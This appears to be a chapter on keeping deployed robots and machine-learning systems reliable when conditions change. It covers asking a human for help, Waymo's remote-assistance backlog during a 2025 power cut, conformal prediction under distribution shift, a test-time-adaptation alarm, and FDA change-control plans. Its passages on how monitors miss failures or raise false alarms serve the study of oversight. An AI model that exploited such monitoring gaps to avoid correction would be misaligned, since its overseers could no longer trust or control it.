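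The first limit restricts irreversible mistakes. Suppose a wrong choice near the start would make the agent lose one point at every later step, and the agent makes that choice with probability $p$. The expected loss is then about $pT$, so $R(T)/T$ can approach zero only if $p$ does too. The theorem doesn't rule out disasters that the mentor would also cause.

The key assumption is local generalisation, which means that what is right in one situation is a good guide to similar situations and a worse guide to less similar ones. This limits the number of questions a robot has to ask. Suppose, as a simplified example, that parcels differ only in length, up to 100 cm, and a grip that works for one parcel works for any other within 2 cm of its length. The robot asks only when a parcel's length differs by more than 2 cm from that of every parcel it has already asked about. The lengths it asks about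 are therefore all more than 2 cm apart, so it asks about at most 50 parcels, whether it handles ten thousand or ten million.

With three such features, the limit rises to $50^3$, or 125,000 questions. A picture has far more than three features, so the same reasoning gives no useful limit unless someone finds a few features that matter. The theorem also requires the agent to measure similarity perfectly, which Plaut calls unrealistic, and restricts how complicated the right behaviour can be. He presents the algorithm as support for the general approach, not as something to install in a robot.

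A second theorem covers agents with no mentor. It assumes that abstaining always gives zero reward and that acting is known to be worthwhile in familiar situations. If the reward can't change suddenly as situations become less familiar, the agent can try less familiar situations in small steps. For example, if the reward for acting is 1 for a standard box and falls by at most 0.1 per centimetre of extra length, the robot can try boxes up to 10 cm longer without an expected loss. The proof also assumes that situations arrive independently from a fixed distribution, which would not hold when a lorry delivers several hundred identical tubes.

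Critics of this approach can object that asking is too burdensome and that the mentor may be busy or absent. Plaut accepts that one person can supervise only so many agents, but replies that nobody should deploy agents in high-stakes work if people can't at least partly supervise them. He considers commercial pressure to deploy them anyway a reason to study abstention. His rule is reasonable for deployment, but his first theorem covers the number of questions over the long run and leaves out how many arrive at the same time.

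### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. A car may also ask a remote worker to confirm that it should proceed, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog.

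In a later filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The first hours caused few problems. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal, and at about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended its service. Its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. The count includes ordinary traffic delays, so it overstates the number of cars waiting for an answer.

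*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account of the same evening. The agency identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and most of the reports came after Waymo had suspended its service. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. A stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars, but the city documented at least four and thinks its records are incomplete.

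The average workload would have given little warning of this. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote workers on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, as of February 2026. If each of the 829 cars needed help once an hour at random times, and each request took 30 seconds (both figures are invented for illustration), about seven workers would be busy on average. If all 829 cars asked at once, 70 workers with no other requests to handle would need six minutes to answer them. A team that is large enough for independent requests can therefore be overwhelmed when a common cause makes many cars ask together.

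The cars' fallback was to wait. Waiting is usually safe for a robot arm, but a car that waits at a junction can block an ambulance or, as happened that evening, other robotaxis. Stanford CIS, a law-school centre that studies technology, suggests that such a jam may be hard to clear if the system treats each car as independent. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software.

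Waymo's changes support that diagnosis. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now alerts its staff, which in effect adds monitoring of the whole stream of requests to the checks each car was already making. The company can also mark a region as having a power cut, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote operations as well, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

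Marking power cuts doesn't prepare the fleet for other conditions. In November 2026, several robotaxis got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco, and Waymo paused its service again (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Within a week, the company announced another pause before a forecast storm arrived (ABC News, 2026, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*). Withdrawing the fleet before a storm avoids a rush of requests for help, but it requires a forecast and leaves customers without service.

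### Six robots in a Shanghai shop

In November 2026, the Chinese company AGIBOT livestreamed a test in which six of its G2 humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift in a Shanghai convenience store. NDTV's *Two Humanoid Robots Fail 24-Hour Convenience Store Shift Challenge* (2026) reports that the robots completed 1,730 tasks, including 683 customer greetings and 147 coffees. All but two of the robots performed adequately.

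The cleaning robot came across a full rubbish bin, left the shop and didn't return. The shelf-stocking robot failed less visibly, falling behind because it didn't detect how quickly products were selling. Simple checks would have caught both failures. A rule could have stopped the cleaning robot at the shop door, and comparing the till's sales records with the number of items restocked would have shown that the other robot was restocking too slowly.

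Neither robot is reported to have asked for help, though the staff may have given some. Qubit's Hungarian article *Hat robotból ketten kidőltek egy 24 órás bolti műszak végére* (2026) treats the event mainly as publicity and notes that AGIBOT didn't disclose how many people worked to keep the robots running. The count of 1,730 tasks therefore doesn't show how much the robots could do alone.

Driverless-car companies are no more open about this. Seven answered questions from US senator Ed Markey, who said that none had disclosed how often remote workers step in (Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026)). A customer at warehouse B should ask how often the robots request help, as well as how often they succeed. Robots that sort 99% of parcels correctly but ask for help with one in ten would need 1,000 answers a day at a site that handles 10,000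 parcels. If a new camera caused problems for every robot on the same morning, most of those requests could arrive within an hour.

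## What can be guaranteed after conditions change

Before the robot starts work at warehouse B, the customer may want a guarantee of how often it will be right. Statisticians can give this guarantee for any model, even a poor one, if B's parcels relate in a known way to parcels that someone has already checked. At a new site that relation is often no longer known, and the guarantee then requires either an assumption about the change or new labels from B.

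### Sets of answers with known coverage

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, turns a model's output into a set of possible answers instead of a single one. Coverage is how often the set contains the right answer. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, needs a finished model and a calibration set of labelled cases that played no part in its training. With 99 calibration parcels and a target of 90%, the procedure has three steps:

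1. Give each calibration parcel a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the right chute.
2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
3. For each new parcel, put a chute in the set if 1 minus its probability is no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.85, the set contains every chute with a probability of at least 15%. A parcel with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% for three chutes gets a set containing the first two.

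For $n$ calibration cases and a permitted error rate of $\alpha$, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give the position of the threshold in the sorted list as

$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$$

The brackets mean rounding up. The proof assumes only exchangeability, which means every ordering of the 99 old parcels and the new one is equally likely. The new parcel's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The set contains the right chute if that score is among the 90 lowest, which has a probability of at least 90%. A poor model gets the same coverage as a good one, but its sets are larger.

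The 90% is an average over parcels. At warehouse A, where 90% of parcels are boxes, the prediction sets might contain the right chute for 93% of boxes but only 63% of bags. The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 cases in each, coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about three percentage points.

### Why the guarantee fails at warehouse B

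Suppose that 70% of B's parcels are bags and that the sets cover each type as often as before. Coverage falls to $0.3 \times 93\% + 0.7 \times 63\% = 72\%$. The proof no longer applies because the new parcel is more likely to be a bag than the calibration parcels were, so its score tends to rank higher.

The customs rule causes a similar problem, even though the pictures stay the same. If the sets used to contain the right chute for every padded envelope, and none of them contains the customs desk, coverage falls by eight percentage points. The sets are the same size as before, so the installer sees no warning.

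No method can guarantee coverage for an arbitrary target distribution, as *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) points out. The loss of coverage is at most the total variation distance between source and target, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two. In the example, the probability of a bag rises from 10% to 70%. If nothing else changes, the distance is 0.6, so the bound allows a loss of 60 percentage points when the true loss is 18. With a new camera, pictures from the two sites can be told apart almost perfectly, so the distance is close to 1 and the bound is useless.

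Comparing scores instead of whole pictures gives smaller distances. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap at any value between the share of source scores below it and the share of target scores below it. The paper constructs an example in which this distance is small enough to guarantee 90% coverage in the limit of large samples, while bounds based on total variation can't guarantee it at any setting. But computing the target scores requires the right answers at B, and an installer who has enough of those can recalibrate instead.

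### Recalibrating with parcels from the new site

The most dependable repair is to label some of B's parcels and recalculate the threshold from their scores. The position $k$ can't exceed $n$, so the installer needs at least $1/\alpha - 1$ labeled parcels, which is nine for 90% coverage and 99 for 99%. With fewer, the threshold is infinite and every set contains every chute.

With the minimum of nine cases, the threshold is the highest of the nine scores, and there is a 13% chance ($0.8^9$) that the resulting sets cover less than 80% of B's parcels. The 90% guarantee still holds on average, because other draws of nine would give higher coverage. A few hundred cases make a bad draw much less likely. The cases also have to be typical of later work, so nine boxes from one Monday delivery are a poor basis for setting the threshold for tubes that arrive on Thursday.

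Recalibration works for every kind of shift because it uses correct answers from the new site. It restores coverage but doesn't improve the model. Suppose the model assigns almost no probability to the customs desk for the padded envelopes, which make up 8% of parcels. With a 90% target, the procedure can miss all the envelopes and compensate by covering about 98% of the other parcels. With a 95% target, it can't miss them all, so the threshold rises close to 1 and almost every set contains almost every chute. The customer gets the promised coverage in both cases, but the robot still can't identify the right chute for the envelopes.

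### Reusing the old calibration cases

If only the mix of inputs has changed, the installer can keep A's calibration cases and weight them. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, use the same importance weights $w(x)$ that correct an error estimate for covariate shift. For a new parcel $x$, calibration case $i$ gets the share

$$p_i(x) = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(x_j) + w(x)}$$

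The remaining share belongs to the new parcel. Its score is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite. The threshold is the lowest score at which the shares add up to 90%.

The calibration data can contain too few relevant cases. Suppose A's 99 calibration parcels include only four bags, with the earlier weights of 1/3 for a box and 7 for a bag. A new bag's share of the total weight is then $7/(95 \times \frac{1}{3} + 4 \times 7 + 7)$, or 10.5%. The weights on the known scores therefore add up to less than 90%, so the threshold is infinite and the set contains every chute. This is inconvenient, but four bags are too few to support the guarantee with a smaller set.

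Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. They resampled the test data to create a covariate shift of known form and repeated the experiment 5,000 times. Ordinary split conformal prediction, with a 90% target, averaged 90.2% coverage without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting by the true ratios raised coverage to 90.8%. Using weights from a classifier trained to distinguish the two sets of inputs gave 91.0%.

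That test was easier than one with camera images would be. It had only five input features, and one of the two classifiers assumed exactly the kind of shift the researchers had created. They capped the probabilities from the other, a random forest, because some weights would otherwise have been infinite. The guarantee also has the usual limits of importance weighting, so it doesn't cover the customs rule or the cardboard tubes.

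Barber and colleagues instead choose fixed weights in advance, usually higher for recent cases, and bound the loss of coverage without assuming covariate shift. If $d_i$ is the total variation distance between the distribution of case $i$ and that of the new parcel, and all cases are independent, then

$$\text{loss of coverage} \;\le\; \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(2d_i - d_i^2)}{1 + \sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose a lens has become dirty, and the installer has 100 cases from before, each at a distance of 0.2 from the present conditions, and 100 from the present conditions. With equal weights, the loss of coverage could reach 18 percentage points. Giving the old cases a weight of 0.1 reduces the maximum to about three points. If the conditions haven't changed, any fixed weights give zero loss. The method of Tibshirani and colleagues lacks this guarantee if its estimated weights are wrong.

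The bound depends on distances that nobody knows, so it seldom yields a number that an installer could put in a contract, though it does support the advice to favour recent cases. On records of Australian electricity use, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while the version weighted towards recent data stayed close to the target.

### Correcting the threshold after every answer

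If the robot learns the right answer soon after each decision, it can correct the threshold as it works. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed error rate $\alpha$ with a working value $\alpha_t$, which changes after each case:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the last set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise. With a target error rate of 10% and the researchers' step size of $\gamma = 0.005$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger. A hit raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.0005. These changes cancel out when there is one miss for every nine hits.

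No assumption about the parcels is necessary. Once $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the set contains every chute, so the next answer can't be a miss and $\alpha_t$ rises again. A similar argument stops it from rising far above 1. Adding up all the changes from the first case to the last therefore limits how far the average error can be from the target after $T$ cases:

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \;\le\; \frac{\max\{\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma}{T\gamma}$$

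With $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, the right-hand side is $181/T$. After 10,000 parcels, a full day's work, the average error is within 1.8 percentage points of 10%. After 500 parcels, the bound is 36 percentage points, which is too loose to be useful on the first morning.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee than the usual one because it holds only on average over the stream. A useless method could also satisfy it by listing every chute for nine parcels out of ten and none for the tenth. In practice, the sets may leave out the correct chute for several tubes in a row one afternoon, and the method may compensate with large sets for boxes the next morning. A larger step size shortens such runs but makes the sets swing between too small and too large.

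The method did well in tests on the volatility of 12 stocks. The paper shows four of them in detail, chosen because the ordinary method clearly failed on them. For one of these, the mortgage company Fannie Mae, the ordinary sets failed during the 2008 financial crisis and the adaptive ones did not. Stock prices provide the right answer every day. At warehouse B, a barcode scan after sorting could provide it for the chute, but someone would have to open parcels to find out whether the contents were damaged.

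### Asking for help when the set has several options

A robot can use the size of its prediction set to decide when to ask a person for help, as the KnowNo system does in *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023). A language model receives a description of the scene and an instruction, such as "place the bowl in the microwave", and proposes up to four next steps. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and reads the probability the model assigns to each. Conformal prediction then selects a set of these options. If the set contains only one option, the robot carries it out. If it contains more, for example because the counter holds both a metal bowl and a plastic one, the robot asks which to use.

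If the person always answers correctly, the robot's plan is wrong only when the right option is missing from the set, so the coverage guarantee also applies to the plan. Ren and colleagues used 400 calibration cases and wanted 99% confidence that their particular calibration set would give the coverage they were aiming for. Under those conditions, a developer who wants 85% coverage would have to calibrate for about 89%. Labelling the cases took 1.5 hours for single decisions and four hours for tasks with several steps.

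Tasks with several steps need a different calculation because each action changes what the robot sees next, so the steps aren't exchangeable. KnowNo treats a whole task as one calibration case and scores it by the lowest probability the model gave the right option at any step.

| Test on a real robot | Target | Right plan | Task completed | How often it asked | Completed without ever asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
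| Sorting toy food in several steps | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps | 38% |
| Moving or discarding kitchen items | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks | 51% |

The kitchen robot's plans met its target, but it completed only 76% of the tasks because the guarantee doesn't cover dropped objects. The guarantee also assumes that the scene description is correct. The robot asked for help on two out of three tasks, which would be far too often for a sorting line, though the researchers had deliberately made these instructions ambiguous.

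They also tried GPT-3.5, an older language model that tended to favour the last two options on the list regardless of what they were. Its plans still met the target, at 87%, but it needed help 86% of the time. The guarantee covers only scenes from the same distribution as the calibration cases, so moving to warehouse B would require another few hours of labelling.

### An alarm for a model that keeps changing

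A model that adapts during use may get worse after the installer has tested it. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, designed an alarm for this situation. Let $U$ be an upper confidence limit on the original model's error at the source, and $L_t$ a lower limit on the average error of the adapting model so far. The alarm goes off when

$$L_t > U + \epsilon_{\text{tol}}$$

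where $\epsilon_{\text{tol}}$ is the increase in error that the operator will tolerate. If $U$ is 4% and the tolerance is five points, the alarm goes off once the average error is almost certainly above 9%. An ordinary confidence limit, checked every hour, would sooner or later cause a false alarm by chance. The lower limit here is wide enough to hold at all times together. In the experiments, the chance of ever raising a false alarm was at most 20%.

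Without labels, the monitor has to estimate the error rate from the model's own uncertainty. Suppose it flags the least certain answers, and that 6% of A's parcels had a correct answer that was flagged anyway. At B it flags 20% of parcels. If flags on correct answers are no more common at B than at A, they account for at most 6% of B's parcels, so the model is wrong on at least 14%.

The formal assumption is slightly looser. It requires that wrong flags at B not exceed wrong flags at A plus unflagged errors at B. This can still fail. If B's camera makes the model less confident about parcels it sorts correctly, wrong flags might rise to 15% while only 1% of parcels are unflagged errors. The true error is then $20 - 15 + 1 = 6\%$, but the monitor still estimates it at 14% or more and raises a false alarm. Schirmer and colleagues found that the assumption held in nearly all their tests, but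 checking it at a new site requires labels, which the monitor was meant to work without.

The guarantee limits false alarms and not missed ones. This monitor would miss the customs rule, because the model's confidence wouldn't change.

The monitor worked well for the kinds of failure it can detect. With each of the adaptation methods tested, it raised no alarm on ordinary photographs and raised one within 25 batches on severely degraded ones. It also detected the failure when the researchers deliberately made Tent collapse. A collapsed model can be very confident, so the monitor repeatedly runs the current model on 1,000 labelled source examples and resets the uncertainty threshold for flagging an input. For methods that adapt only the last layer, uncertainty was a poor indicator of failure, and the alarm failed under severe degradation until the researchers replaced uncertainty with each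 input's distance from the nearest class.

The monitor averages errors over the whole period, so a long run of good results delays the alarm. If the sorter makes 4% errors for 30 days and then jumps to 20%, the average takes almost 14 more days to pass 9%. Restarting the average every week would shorten the delay, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

### What a trial can establish

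The most familiar guarantee comes from running the robot and counting failures. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of no failures in 300 runs is $(1-p)^{300}$. That chance is below 5% when $p$ is above 1%, so after 300 runs without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 1%.

When some runs fail, the Clopper–Pearson method gives the range of true success rates compatible with the result. NVIDIA, which makes chips and simulators for robots, uses it in a post about testing to show how more runs narrow this range. An observed success rate of 90% is compatible with a true rate between 80.5% and 95.9% after 70 runs, and between 88.0% and 91.8% after 1,030 runs.

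These calculations treat every run as a separate piece of evidence, which is wrong if runs in the same place tend to succeed or fail together. Helix 2.5's 237 successes in 420 attempts give a 95% interval of about 52% to 61% if the attempts are independent. But they took place in 30 homes, about 14 in each. If the results of any two attempts in one home have a correlation of $\rho$, the number of attempts is worth less by a factor of

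$$1 + (14-1)\rho$$

If we assume a correlation of 0.2 for illustration, the factor is 3.6. The 420 attempts are then equivalent to about 117 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 47% to 65%. More attempts in the same homes would narrow the interval only slightly.

To estimate how a robot will do at the next customer's site, a supplier has to count customers rather than picks. Suppose the robot has met its target at all ten warehouses where it has worked, with a million picks at each. By the same calculation as for the 300 runs, it could still fall short at as many as 26% of new sites. Showing that the rate is below 5% would take 59 sites, all successful.

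Conformal prediction gives a useful guarantee with fewer sites. If nine earlier sites and the next one are exchangeable, the next site's success rate has at least a 90% chance of matching or exceeding the lowest of the nine. But suppliers often begin with the easiest sites. If they do, later sites aren't exchangeable with earlier ones and the guarantee doesn't hold.

Repeated adaptation also makes a trial easier to pass by luck. Suppose the installer accepts the robot after 60 test picks without a failure. A version that fails on 5% of picks has a 4.6% chance of passing. If the installer retrains after each failed test and tries up to ten such versions, the chance that one of them passes is about 38%. To keep that chance below 5%, the installer would have to require about 104 picks without a failure from each version.

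### Approving changes before anyone makes them

Regulators of medical devices face the same problem, since a manufacturer may want to retrain a model after approval. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application for each one. The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

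The FDA's 2024 version of the guidance sets out three parts. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer plans to make. The second is a protocol for making them, with procedures for managing data, retraining, measuring performance and releasing the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will limit the risks. The guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer can propose another approach that meets the law. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the final version also explains when a change still requires a new application.

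The FDA's approach still requires evidence after a change, but it sets in advance which evidence the manufacturer must collect, so the manufacturer can't choose an easier test after seeing the results. The approach probably suits batch updates better than a model that adapts to every parcel, because a batch update produces a finished version that someone can test before release.

A sorting robot doesn't need FDA approval, but a supplier and its customers could write a similar plan into their contract. The plan might allow monthly retraining on new kinds of bag but rule out changes to how fragile parcels are routed. Each update would have to pass a fixed-size test on labelled parcels from every site, and the supplier would restore the old version if the failure rate rose afterwards. If warehouse B began to accept cardboard tubes, which the plan didn't mention, the supplier and the customer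 would have to agree on a new test before the robot handled them.
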